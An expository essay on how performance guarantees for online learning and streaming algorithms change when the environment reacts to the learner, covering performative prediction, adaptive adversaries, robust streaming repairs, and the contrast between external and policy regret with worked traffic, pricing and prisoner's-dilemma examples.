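# Evaluating AI Learners When the Environment Adapts to Their Behaviour

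## What a performance guarantee assumes about the world

A machine-learning system that picks among options, such as prices, delivery routes or models for scoring loan applicants, and adjusts its picks as results come in is called a learner. Whatever supplies its data and losses is called the environment. Researchers often prove a performance guarantee for a learner, which is a bound on how much worse it can do than some alternative, typically the best single option in hindsight. The comparison is simple when the alternative would have faced the same data. Two rain forecasts, for example, can be scored against the same week of weather because neither affects the rain. But customers, drivers and borrowers respond to prices, routes and credit scores, so a different choice would have produced different data, and it is no longer obvious what the learner is being compared with.

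### Two ways to set up a learning problem

In supervised learning, the learner starts from examples that pair features with an outcome. For car trips, the features might be the road, the hour and the weather, and the outcome might be how many minutes the trip took. A model is a rule that predicts the outcome from the features. A loss function assigns a number to each mistake, such as the squared difference between predicted and actual minutes. The goal is a model with low expected loss, or risk, which is the average loss over the whole population of trips. Statisticians describe that population with a probability distribution, and training searches for such a model using a finite sample from it. The standard theory treats the distribution as fixed. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out that this formulation leaves no room for a model's predictions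 to change the process that generates the data.

Online learning does not assume that all inputs come from a single distribution. "Online" means that the learner must decide before all the inputs are in. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) sets out the basic protocol. In each round, the learner picks an action from a fixed list, observes the payoff every action on the list would have given in that round, and collects the payoff of the one it picked. One round need not resemble the next. Much of the literature counts losses instead of payoffs, which changes only the sign. The learner's score is its cumulative loss over all rounds, which is usually compared with that of the best fixed action.

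A learner has full feedback if it observes the payoffs of all actions, including those it didn't take. A small investor is roughly in this position, because she can look up the prices of shares she doesn't own. Many learners get far less information. Under bandit feedback, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, the learner observes only the payoff of the action it took. For example, a shop that charged 12 euros on Monday knows how many people bought at that price but can only guess how many would have bought at 10. Such a learner has to spend some rounds on actions that look inferior to find out about them, which makes its guarantees weaker.

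### The parts of a guarantee

A guarantee in either setting specifies the environments it covers, the benchmark it uses, and the gap it allows between the learner and that benchmark. For example, exponential weights is a standard online method that makes an action more likely the higher its total payoff so far. Its guarantee covers all sequences of payoffs within a known range and compares the learner with the best single action in hindsight. The allowed gap per round shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of rounds. With two actions and payoffs between 0 and 1, Hartline's bound gives an expected shortfall of at most 0.17 per round after 100 rounds, and less than 0.02 after 10,000.

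Enlarging the set of environments can make a good method useless, even when the program and the benchmark stay the same. "Follow the leader" always picks the action with the best total so far. This rule is optimal when each round's payoffs come independently from one unknown distribution. But Hartline gives a two-action sequence on which the current leader always yields nothing in the next round. The rule earns zero on this sequence, while playing either action throughout earns about half of what was possible.

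The benchmark also depends on a condition that is easy to miss. The classical online model is, in Hartline's word, "stateless", meaning that an action affects the payoff in its own round and nothing afterwards. Under this condition, changing the learner's actions would not change the payoffs recorded for each action in each round, so the benchmark is what the other action would have earned. Without it, the inequality may well still hold, since it is arithmetic on recorded payoffs, but it can no longer be read as a claim about how the alternative would have done.

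### Reaction and drift

An environment reacts when its later behaviour depends on what the learner does. It drifts when it changes in ways that would have happened whatever the learner did. For example, traffic drifts when a new bridge opens or a school holiday begins, but it reacts when a side street fills up because an app recommended it.

Drift and reaction call for different responses, but they can look identical in the data, since both appear as a shift between last month's distribution and this month's. Under pure drift, refitting the model to recent data is sensible because refitting cannot affect future data. Under reaction, the refitted model will shift the data again. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, call the two kinds of shift exogenous and endogenous and argue that real settings rarely contain only one. They model each period's data as a weighted mix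 of a part that responds to the deployed model and a part that changes independently of it. The weight is a mathematical convenience, and an operator working from a log of trips would have to estimate it.

An environment can react to a learner even if nobody in it is hostile or aware of the learner. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of medical risk scores, which influence what physicians and patients do and so change later health outcomes. A patient whom the model flags as high-risk may get treatment and stay well, and the next data set then contains a healthy person with high-risk features.

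Some reactions also build up over time. In the model of *Learning and Dynamic Route Recommendation Under Unknown Traveler Compliance and Road Conditions* (2026), a run of reliable route advice raises the share of travellers who comply with later advice. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) mentions the opposite risk, that drivers may learn to ignore a recommender. In that case, bad advice slows a trip now and also reduces the recommender's influence over later traffic.

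### One navigation app, two answers

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) reports experiments with a congestion game that is simple enough to work out by hand. Two identical roads connect the same two places. If n of N commuters take a road, the trip on it takes 20 + 80n/N minutes, so everyone travels for 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 minutes if they all take the same road.

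Suppose an app recommends road A to 50 commuters. Forty-seven follow the recommendation, and the other three habitually do the opposite. Road A then takes 95.2 minutes and road B takes 24.8. How would the app have done if it had recommended road B instead?

The answer depends on whether the traffic is held fixed or allowed to respond. If a single obedient driver moves to B and everyone else stays in place, that driver's trip takes 26.4 minutes, a saving of almost 69. But if the app had recommended B, the same 47 drivers would have gone there, the three contrarians would have moved to A, and the trip on B would have taken 95.2 minutes, which saves nothing. The table gives the trip time in minutes for a driver who follows the advice, and includes an even spread of drivers as a third policy.

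| Advice | Traffic held fixed | Traffic responding |
|---|---|---|
| Road A for everyone | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| Road B for everyone | 26.4 | 95.2 |
| Drivers spread evenly | 60.8 | 60.0 |

Both columns are correct. A commuter can use the first to judge whether the other road would have been better, and the operator can use the second to judge the same about other advice. (Learning theorists call the first kind of shortfall external regret and the second kind policy regret.) But the first column is misleading when used to judge the operator's policy. It puts "road B for everyone" at the top, although that policy ties for last, and it makes the even spread look like a mediocre compromise. Better measurement would not help, because even if sensors on both roads gave the operator full feedback, the reading for B would accurately describe a road with three cars on it.

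Ezaki and colleagues also ran the game with 50 AI agents, all copies of one small OpenAI language model. Each agent had the rules and a record of its own recent trips. In a typical run without any traffic report, the agents at one point split 29 to 21 between the two roads. Any one of the 29 could have saved about 11 minutes by switching alone. All 29 switched, 19 of the other 21 stayed where they were, and the next split was 2 to 48. Across the runs, almost every agent changed roads every round, and the average trip took 96 minutes. A daily tip naming the less crowded road cut this to 64. When the experimenters added a one-sentence warning that many drivers would see the same tip and switch, the average rose to 95 minutes. About 96% of the agents ended up on the same road, because the warning of a rush to the emptier road kept them off it. Groups of human players who received the same tip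 and warning stayed close to an even split, so the second column of the table depends on the drivers as well as the roads.

The two answers also differ on realistic maps. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, fed route recommendations from services such as Google Maps, Bing Maps and TomTom into a traffic simulator for Florence, Milan and Rome, raising the share of cars that followed them from zero to all. In heavy traffic in Rome, carbon dioxide emissions were lowest when between 20% and 70% of cars followed the advice, depending on the service. Beyond certain levels, Bing Maps routes pushed emissions as much as 9.1% above those of a city with no navigation service. A trial with a few users there would have found a real benefit but been a poor guide to universal use. In Milan, however, the Google Maps and TomTom routes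 still cut emissions by 19% to 22% at full adoption. The simulation omits part of the feedback between advice and traffic, because the researchers requested routes based on typical traffic and the advice therefore did not respond to the simulated cars.

Observing the second answer directly requires changing the advice and letting traffic respond. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes how Google did this in ten US cities over six months. On alternating days, Google Maps steered trips citywide away from roughly 100 congested road segments in each city. Fewer than 2% of observed trips received different advice, but median speeds on the targeted segments rose by around 2%, and drivers who did not use the app also benefited. Comparing rerouted drivers with other drivers on the same day would have missed part of that effect, because traffic had changed for the other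 drivers too.

### Predictions that alter what they predict

Economists encountered this problem long before machine learning researchers did. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern, who later co-founded game theory, argued that economic forecasting with the tools of theory and statistics was impossible, because people would react to any sufficiently authoritative forecast in ways that made it wrong. Traffic forecasts can fail in this way. Predictions can also make themselves come true. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip, displays it prominently for that reason, and so gets the click.

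Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, who worked on the effect of polls on elections, replied formally to Morgenstern in the same year. They asked whether a forecast can still come true after people have had the chance to act on it, and concluded that it can if the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. Suppose a radio station forecasts the share of drivers who will take road A, and that a higher forecast gradually puts more drivers off. A forecast of 0% is then too low and one of 100% is too high, so some forecast in between must be correct. Without continuity, there may be no correct forecast. If every driver takes A when the forecast is 50% or less, and B otherwise, the actual share is always 100% or 0% and never matches the forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses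 that to find the correct forecast in practice, the forecaster must know how people will respond, including how far they believe the forecast.

*Econometric Policy Evaluation* (Lucas, 1976) moved the argument from forecasts to policies. Lucas accepted that the large statistical models of the economy forecast well over short horizons, but denied that this was any evidence that they could compare policies. The models' parameters summarise how people make decisions, and people decide differently once the policy changes. For example, an apparent trade-off between inflation and output can look stable for years and still vanish when a government tries to exploit it, because people come to expect the higher inflation. Forecasters coped by letting their parameters drift and re-estimating them. Lucas suspected that part of this drift was people adapting. In the terms used above, that part would be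 reaction that the forecasters had recorded as drift.

Machine learning got its own formal version of the problem, called performative prediction, only in 2020. Perdomo, one of its founders, has since returned to Morgenstern's question in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025). The paper proves that accurate predictions of social events are always possible and computationally efficient, however they influence the data, but also shows that they are often undesirable. For example, a forecast that a bank will fail will be accurate if enough depositors believe it.

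## Inputs fixed in advance and inputs that respond

The guarantee for exponential weights covers every sequence of payoffs within a known range, but "every sequence" can mean either sequences fixed before the learner starts or sequences in which each payoff depends on what the learner has just done. The two readings are equivalent if the learner is deterministic, because anyone who knows its program can work out its choices in advance. They can differ greatly if the learner randomises, and much of the classical theory of randomised algorithms covers only sequences fixed in advance.

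Theorists call whatever supplies the inputs an adversary, without implying malice. A guarantee against all adversaries of some type holds in every environment of that type, including the worst one. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) allows the adversary any strategy, harmful or not. Drivers who respond to a navigation app count as an adversary in this sense, and *Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues, 2021) uses such an app as an example.

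### Three kinds of adversary

The standard definitions come from *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms* (Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues, 1990), which studies problems where requests arrive one at a time and an algorithm must answer each before it sees the next. In paging, the usual example, a computer's fast memory holds K pages, and each request is for a page. If the page is missing from fast memory, the algorithm fetches it, for a penalty of 1, and chooses another page to remove.

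The adversary issues the requests and also has to serve them itself, and its own bill is the yardstick. An algorithm is c-competitive against a type of adversary if its expected cost is at most c times the adversary's, plus a constant. There are three types:

- An oblivious adversary knows the algorithm's program but writes down all the requests before the algorithm flips a coin. It then serves them at the lowest possible cost.
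- An adaptive online adversary chooses each request after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers. It has to serve each request immediately, before the algorithm does.
- An adaptive offline adversary also chooses requests in response to the algorithm's answers, but it serves them all at the end, at the lowest cost that hindsight allows.

Randomisation helps a great deal against an oblivious adversary. No deterministic paging algorithm can achieve a competitive ratio better than K, since an adversary can keep requesting whichever page the algorithm has just removed. The best randomised algorithm achieves H_K = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, which is about 5.2 for a memory of K = 100 pages.

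Randomisation does not help against an adaptive offline adversary. Ben-David and colleagues proved that if some randomised algorithm is c-competitive against every such adversary, then some deterministic algorithm is too. The argument treats a randomised algorithm as a probability distribution over deterministic ones. An oblivious adversary needs one list of requests that is bad for most of these algorithms at once, whereas an adaptive adversary can watch the answers and tailor its requests to the algorithm that was drawn. Suppose an adaptive adversary had a strategy that pushed every deterministic algorithm above the ratio c. That strategy would also push the randomised algorithm above c on average, which contradicts the assumption, so no such strategy exists. If each request has finitely many possible answers, the algorithm therefore always has an answer that leaves the adversary unable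 to force the ratio above c. A rule that picks those answers is the deterministic algorithm.

The adaptive online adversary lies in between. If an algorithm G is c-competitive against it, and another algorithm H is d-competitive against oblivious adversaries, then G is at worst (c × d)-competitive against adaptive offline adversaries. The proof has an adaptive offline adversary issue requests in response to G, while H serves the same requests on the side. The requests and H's answers together form an adaptive online adversary, so G's loss is at most c times H's. Because the requests respond only to G and don't depend on H's random choices, H's guarantee against oblivious adversaries applies, and its loss is at most d times the optimum.

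Random eviction, which throws out a page at random, shows that this bound can be exact.

| Paging algorithm | Adversary | Ratio | With K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best deterministic | Any of the three | K | 100 |
| Best randomised | Oblivious | H_K | 5.2 |
| Random eviction | Adaptive online | K | 100 |
| Random eviction | Adaptive offline | K × H_K | 519 |

Together, the two theorems imply that if a randomised algorithm has ratio c against adaptive online adversaries, then there is a deterministic algorithm with ratio at most c². They don't guarantee that the deterministic algorithm is computable. Ben-David and colleagues cite a game in which a computable randomised algorithm has a ratio of 1, but no computable deterministic algorithm achieves any finite ratio.

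### Environments with limited memory

Online learning theorists usually write the environment's reaction into the loss function. In the notation of Arora and colleagues, the learner takes actions x_1, x_2 and so on, and its loss in round t is f_t(x_1, …, x_t), a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on all its actions so far. The adversary loses no power by choosing all these functions before play begins, because each one already specifies a response to every possible history.

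An adversary is oblivious if f_t depends only on the current action x_t. It is m-memory-bounded if f_t depends only on the current action and the m actions before it, so that

f_t(x_1, …, x_t) = f_t(y_1, …, y_{t−m−1}, x_{t−m}, …, x_t)

whatever the older actions x and y were. An oblivious adversary has m = 0, and a general adaptive adversary has no limit on its memory.

*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) illustrates the less adaptive environments with an investor who holds one share at a time. If she is too small to move prices, the market is oblivious. If her broker charges a commission for each switch, her loss also depends on what she held yesterday, which gives a memory of 1. Losses that arrive m rounds late give a memory of m. If travellers comply more readily after a long run of good advice, there may be no fixed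 m, unless old experiences eventually stop mattering.

An adversary can be oblivious even when people react within a round. Suppose f_t(x_t) is the trip time that results from today's advice after drivers have responded to it. If yesterday's advice has no effect on f_t, the app faces an oblivious adversary, because f_t already includes the drivers' response to today's advice.

### How a proof for fixed inputs breaks

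A typical guarantee for a randomised algorithm is that, for any stream of inputs, its answer is within 5% of the truth with probability at least 99%. The proof first fixes a stream, then shows that at most 1% of the possible outcomes of the algorithm's coin flips lead to a bad answer on that stream. Since the stream was arbitrary, the bound holds for every stream.

But the 1% of coin flips that are bad differs from stream to stream. The algorithm's published answers reveal information about its coin flips, so if later inputs depend on those answers, the stream can drift towards one for which the actual flips are bad. The proof doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that most coin flips are good for any one stream, not that most are good for all streams at once.

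Woodruff and Zhou (2026), in *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms*, illustrate the break with a classic method for estimating F2, the sum of the squared counts of all items in a stream. Network operators use F2 to monitor traffic, for instance, and storing every count would take too much memory. The method assigns each item a random sign, +1 or −1, and stores a single number, the sum of all counts multiplied by their signs. The square of that number equals F2 on average, because the cross terms between different items cancel. (Practical versions average many such numbers.)

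Now suppose a user adds items one at a time and keeps an item only if the estimate goes up. The first item gives an estimate of 1. A second item raises it to 4 if the two signs match and lowers it to 0 if they differ, so the user keeps it only if they match. Every later item is also kept only if its sign matches. Out of 100 candidates, the user keeps about 50, each with a count of 1, so the true F2 is about 50. But the kept items all have the same sign, so the stored number is about 50 or −50, and the estimate is about 2,500. Woodruff and Zhou describe a similar procedure that defeats a sketch with many counters. People normally tune a system by keeping the changes that raise a score, so a user can cause this error without intending an attack.

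### A random sample of a stream that responds

Even plain random sampling can fail when the environment responds to it. Suppose a sampler keeps each item of a stream independently with some fixed probability. If the stream is fixed in advance and the sample is large enough, the sample's median will very probably be close to the stream's. *The Adversarial Robustness of Sampling* (Ben-Eliezer and Yogev, 2019) gives a strategy that defeats this sampler and is simple enough to carry out by hand. The environment sends the midpoint of a range of numbers, moves to the upper half of the range if the sampler keeps the item and to the lower half if it doesn't, and repeats. Here is one possible run, starting from the range 0 to 64.

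| Round | Range | Item sent | Sampler |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–64 | 32 | skips it |
| 2 | 0–32 | 16 | keeps it |
| 3 | 16–32 | 24 | skips it |
| 4 | 16–24 | 20 | skips it |
| 5 | 16–20 | 18 | keeps it |
| 6 | 18–20 | 19 | skips it |

The sample contains 16 and 18, the two smallest of the six items. The sample always consists of the smallest items, because each new item is larger than every item the sampler has kept and smaller than every item it has skipped. If the stream has 10,000 items and the sampler keeps about 1% of them, the sample consists of roughly the 100 smallest, and its median is near the 0.5th percentile of the stream.

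The coin is fair throughout, and the environment picks each item before the flip that decides whether it enters the sample, so every item has the same chance of being included. A large sample gives a good estimate of any single quantity chosen in advance, such as the share of the stream below 20. But the quantity that the sample gets badly wrong depends on the coin flips. In the run above, it is the share of items below 18.5, which is 100% in the sample and 33% in the stream, and nobody could have known in round 1 that 18.5 would matter.

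This suggests fixing the problem by taking a sample large enough to answer every possible question accurately at once. Ben-Eliezer and Yogev prove that this works. Suppose there are R questions, each about the share of items in some set. A standard sampler that keeps k items answers all of them to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, if k is at least 2(ln R + ln(2/δ))/ε². For a million possible thresholds, an error of 10 percentage points and a failure probability of 1%, about 3,800 items are enough, however long the stream is and however it responds. For streams fixed in advance, the VC dimension, a measure of complexity, replaces ln R, and for thresholds it equals 1 no matter how many there are.

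The halving strategy is mostly a theoretical threat, because halving a range 10,000 times takes numbers with about 10,000 binary digits, and real data are much coarser. Alon and colleagues later showed that a sample of bounded size can handle a collection of questions on every responding stream exactly when the collection is learnable online, meaning that its Littlestone dimension is finite. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best deterministic learner while some rule in the collection is right every time. It is infinite for thresholds on the real line, because an adversary can keep halving the range indefinitely.

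### What responding streams cost in memory

A somewhat larger sample is enough to handle adaptivity in some problems, but others have no such easy fix. In *Separating Adaptive Streaming from Oblivious Streaming*, Kaplan, Mansour and colleagues (2021) construct, for every number w, a streaming problem that requires memory of at least w when the stream is adaptive but only on the order of (log w)² when it is oblivious. Adaptivity therefore raises the memory requirement from polylogarithmic to polynomial. If w is a million, (log w)² is about 400, ignoring constants.

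Kaplan and colleagues construct a stream that begins with a data set and continues with questions about averages over it. An algorithm with little memory cannot store the data set, but a small random sample is enough for questions fixed in advance. An analyst who chooses each question based on earlier answers can gradually work out which records are in the sample, then ask a question for which the sample is unrepresentative. Kaplan and colleagues use techniques from cryptography to extend this attack from sampling to every method with small memory.

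The problem is artificial, but a gap also appears in a much simpler task. *Streaming algorithms for the missing item finding problem* (2022) considers an algorithm that sees r numbers between 1 and n and has to name one that has not appeared. An app that suggests a free parking space does roughly the same thing. If drivers ignore the app and the car park is not nearly full, a few random guesses made at the start will probably include a space that stays free. But if each driver takes the space the app has just suggested, the app has to find a new one every time. The memory needed then grows like 1 + r²/n, up to logarithmic factors. With a million spaces, this is negligible for 1,000 arrivals but reaches about 10,000 for 100,000 arrivals.

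### Repairs

The most direct fix is to use a deterministic algorithm. If it is correct on every fixed stream, it is also correct on every responding one, because it makes no random choices for the stream to depend on. But it can need a prohibitive amount of memory. *A Framework for Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms* (Ben-Eliezer, Jayaram and colleagues, 2020) compares the options for counting the distinct items in a stream to within a fixed percentage. A randomised algorithm for fixed streams needs memory that grows with the logarithm of n, the number of possible items, while every deterministic algorithm needs memory proportional to n.

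Their own repair keeps the randomness and limits how often the output changes. The program rounds its estimate to steps of, say, 10%, so the published figure changes only when the true value has moved appreciably. A count that rises from 1 to a million passes through only about 145 such steps. The program runs about that many copies of an ordinary algorithm, each making its own random choices. When the figure has to change, it publishes one copy's answer, then retires that copy and switches to the next, so each copy reveals little about its random choices. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of possible changes, called the flip number. This is manageable when items only arrive, but if they can also leave, someone who repeatedly inserts and deletes a single item can make the flip number as large as the length of the stream.

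*Adversarially Robust Streaming Algorithms via Differential Privacy* (Hassidim, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) instead hides the algorithm's random bits. Many copies of the algorithm process the stream in parallel, and the program publishes a noisy median of their estimates. This method uses differential privacy, a standard for publishing statistics about people under which changing any one person's record can only slightly change the probabilities of the published results. Here each copy's random bits are treated as a record, so an observer learns almost nothing about the bits of any one copy. The memory overhead then grows with the square root of the flip number, which is about 12 instead of 145 in the counting example, though extra logarithmic factors could easily cancel a saving of that size. The square root is close to the best possible for a fully general method, since the problem that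 Kaplan and colleagues constructed requires about that much.

Better results are possible for specific problems. Researchers widely conjectured that estimating F2 with deletions required memory proportional to n. *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, 2026) refuted this with a method that starts new copies partway through the stream, using fresh random bits. Methods like the random-sign sketch, which draw all their random bits at the start and then keep a linear summary, do need memory proportional to n, because enough questions will eventually reveal those bits. *Finding missing items requires strong forms of randomness* (Chakrabarti and Stoeckl, 2023) had already found a similar gap in memory for the parking-space problem between drawing random bits only at the start and drawing them along the way.

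In November 2026, Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues reduced the memory needed for F2 to what fixed streams require, apart from factors logarithmic in n, in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*. The results were verified in the proof checker Lean. They also improved the bound on how many records are needed when analysts keep asking new questions of the same data. Answering 10,000 successive questions to within 0.05 would take on the order of 4 million records if each question had a fresh sample. Their method needs on the order of 2,400, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

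Another option is to assume less about the environment. Ben-Eliezer, Onak and Silwal (2025), in *Robust Streaming Against Low-Memory Adversaries*, consider environments that receive the algorithm's latest output and can carry only k bits of information from one round to the next. Making the algorithm robust to these environments multiplies the memory it needs by a factor that grows like 2^k, which is manageable when k is very small but impractical at k = 50. Whether a crowd of users carries over so little information is an empirical question, and probably a hard one.

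### A test for any guarantee

If the proof of a guarantee needs the inputs to be independent of the learner's random choices, the guarantee does not cover an environment that sees the learner's outputs and reacts to them. Covering such an environment requires a new proof or a repair. The usual proofs for the random-sign sketch and for small random samples need this independence, but proofs for deterministic algorithms never do.

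Exponential weights also passes the test, although it is randomised. In each round it makes a fresh draw from probabilities that depend only on past payoffs, and its bound holds for any payoffs the environment sets before seeing that round's draw. Passing the test keeps the bound valid, but only for external regret, not policy regret.

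## External regret and policy regret

External regret and policy regret both take the learner's total loss and subtract the loss of a benchmark. Let X_1, …, X_T be the actions that the learner took over T rounds, let y be a fixed action, and let f_t again be the loss in round t, given all the actions so far. Arora and colleagues define the two quantities as follows, where E is the average over the learner's random choices and Σ adds up the rounds from 1 to T:

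External regret = E[Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, X_t)] − min_y E[Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, y)]

Policy regret = E[Σ f_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, X_t)] − min_y Σ f_t(y, …, y, y)

The two regrets differ only in their last term. External regret uses f_t(X_1, …, X_{t−1}, y), which replaces the current action with y but keeps the environment's reaction to the learner's actual past actions. Policy regret uses f_t(y, …, y), in which the environment reacts to a learner that has played y in every round. An oblivious adversary ignores past actions, so against it the two terms, and therefore the two regrets, are equal.

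Each term of the external benchmark describes a switch to y that the learner could have made in round t after its actual history. The sum over all rounds could not have been achieved, because the learner would have to play y in every round while the environment kept reacting as if the learner had played X_1, X_2 and so on. External regret therefore adds up the gains from T separate one-round switches and leaves out each switch's effect on later rounds.

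These formulas include any same-round reaction in f_t. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) instead writes the opponent's reply separately from the learner's action. External regret then holds the whole reply fixed, including the reply to the current action, while policy regret recomputes it. The two columns in the navigation example follow this second convention. An app that always recommends road A has an external regret of 68.8 minutes per trip (95.2 − 26.4) and a policy regret of 35.2 minutes (95.2 − 60.0).

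### Making the competitors look bad

The external-regret bounds for exponential weights and EXP3, its version for bandit feedback, still hold against an adaptive adversary. With k actions and T rounds, EXP3's external regret is at most √(7Tk ln k), which is about 0.03 per round for two actions and 10,000 rounds.

A bound on external regret can be true but useless. Suppose a daily newsletter can use plain or clickbait subject lines, and its loss each day is the share of subscribers who delete the issue unread. This is normally 10% for both kinds, but clickbait annoys subscribers so much that they all delete the next day's issue, whatever its subject line. Over 1,000 days, a newsletter that always uses plain subject lines has a total loss of 100, and one that always uses clickbait has a total loss of about 999. Both have zero external regret, because once the previous day's subject line is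 fixed, either kind would produce the same loss today. The same is true of every sequence of subject lines, so EXP3's bound would hold for any other method too. The policy regret is 0 for always using plain subject lines and about 899 for always using clickbait.

Arora and colleagues use this kind of case to argue that external regret measures the wrong thing when the adversary is adaptive. A learner can lower its external regret by reducing its own loss or by increasing the benchmark's. Suppose that whenever a learner takes a certain action, the environment assigns a loss of 1 to every action in the next round. If the learner repeats that action forever, its external regret stops growing, because every competing action now incurs the same loss. Arora and colleagues write that such an algorithm is "merely learning how to make its competitors look bad". A proof of low external regret doesn't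 rule out this behaviour, though few people would design it on purpose.

### When the two notions conflict

Plain subject lines do well on both measures, so a newsletter could at least aim for low regret of both kinds. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that this is not always possible. They construct an environment in which every sequence of actions with low policy regret has high external regret, and every sequence with low external regret has high policy regret. ("High" here means growing in proportion to T.)

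The two abstract actions in the construction can be read as a shop charging a fair price or overcharging. Customers come only if the shop charged a fair price on both of the previous two days. When they come, the shop earns 1/2 by charging a fair price and 1 by overcharging. When they stay away, it earns nothing. Here are the results of three policies over 600 days.

| Policy | Earnings | External regret | Policy regret |
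|---|---|---|---|
| Always fair | 299 | 299 | 0 |
| Two fair days, then one overpriced | 200 | 0 | 99 |
| Always overpriced | 0 | 0 | 299 |

The shop that is always fair earns the most, but its external regret is as large as its earnings. On each of the 598 days when customers came, it could have earned 1 instead of 1/2 by overcharging them. The external benchmark therefore counts earnings of 598 for overcharging, although the customers came only because the shop hadn't overcharged them before.

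No policy can keep both external regret and policy regret low. External regret grows by 1/2 whenever customers come and the shop charges them a fair price, so a shop with low external regret must overcharge almost every time they come. It then needs two days without customers to win them back, so it earns at most about T/3. Low policy regret requires earnings of about T/2. Overcharging gains an extra 1/2 that day but loses 1/2 on each of the next two, so the shop must charge a fair price on nearly every day, which brings its external regret to about T/2.

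The paper itself puts the price of low external regret higher, concluding that total earnings must grow more slowly than T. The three-day cycle in the table shows that a third of T is possible, but this still leaves a policy regret of about T/6, so the theorem stands. (A sketch in the body of the paper also lets runs of the other action pay. That version would not work, because a shop that alternated between two fair days and two overpriced ones would do well on both measures.)

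Arora, Dinitz and colleagues doubt that such conflicts matter much when the other side is pursuing its own interests. They prove that if both players use stable no-external-regret algorithms, both also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the last few actions it observed barely changes what it does next. Exponential weights is stable. In a game of a million rounds, changing the opponent's last ten actions shifts the algorithm's probabilities by at most 0.01 in total. But self-interest alone doesn't make a player stable. The shop's customers have good reason to avoid a shop that overcharges, and they all leave after a single overpriced day.

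### The repeated prisoner's dilemma

Two stable learners can have low external regret and low policy regret and still do badly. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0.

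Defecting always gives a player a higher reward than cooperating when the other player's action is held fixed. The difference is 0.4 if the other player cooperates and 0.2 if the other player defects. Each round in which a player cooperates therefore adds at least 0.2 to that player's external regret. A player with low external regret has to defect in almost every round, and two such players end up with 0.2 each per round.

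Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and get 0.6 per round each, or 60 over 100 rounds. External regret compares this total with the 100 a player would get by defecting every round against an opponent who kept cooperating, so each player has an external regret of 40. But a tit-for-tat opponent would start defecting in round 2, so constant defection would actually earn 1 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.8.

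If both players use exponential weights instead, they end up defecting, and their policy regret is also low. An opponent using exponential weights learns to defect whatever the other player does, so no fixed action would have earned more than about 0.2 per round. Policy regret compares the learner with what it could have achieved against this particular opponent, so it can be low even when the learner earns very little.

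### What each notion is good for

External regret has the advantage of requiring almost no assumptions. *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games* (Soleymani and Piliouras, 2026) notes that the classical guarantees hold for each learner individually, without any model of its opponents. In a repeated game whose payoffs depend only on the current actions, low external regret also means that a player's average payoff cannot fall far below what it could have guaranteed in a single round, which is 0.2 in the prisoner's dilemma. This is because some fixed action would have earned at least that much against whatever mix of actions the opponents played.

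This floor is the best anyone can do against a perfect opponent in a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. If both players have low external regret in such a game, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium, in which neither can gain by changing strategy alone. The programs that beat professionals at poker rely on this fact. In other games, low external regret leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed action if the others didn't react.

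In the prisoner's dilemma, the only coarse correlated equilibrium is mutual defection. Soleymani and Piliouras give an algorithm that keeps external regret below a constant, however long the game lasts, when all players use it. For two players with two actions each, the constant is about 366. If each act of cooperation adds at least 0.2 to a player's regret, each player cooperates in at most about 1,830 rounds on average, even over a million rounds. A better bound on external regret in this game therefore means that the players move sooner to mutual defection, which leaves both worse off than mutual cooperation.

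Policy regret is the right measure for someone choosing between policies that others will respond to. Nguyen-Tang and Arora give the example of a government that sets tax rates while its citizens react, for example by moving to a state with more generous rates. External regret measures how a higher rate would have done with the people who stayed because the rate was low, while policy regret accounts for the people who would have left. If citizens always respond in their own best interest, the policy-regret benchmark is the Stackelberg value, the payoff a player gets by committing first to its best strategy while the other player best-responds.

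### Can anyone observe the counterfactual?

Policy regret is open to the objection that it depends on losses nobody observed, because the learner did not play y throughout. External regret is open to the same objection under bandit feedback, but theorists don't usually abandon it for that reason. Instead, they design learners that try each action often enough to estimate the missing losses.

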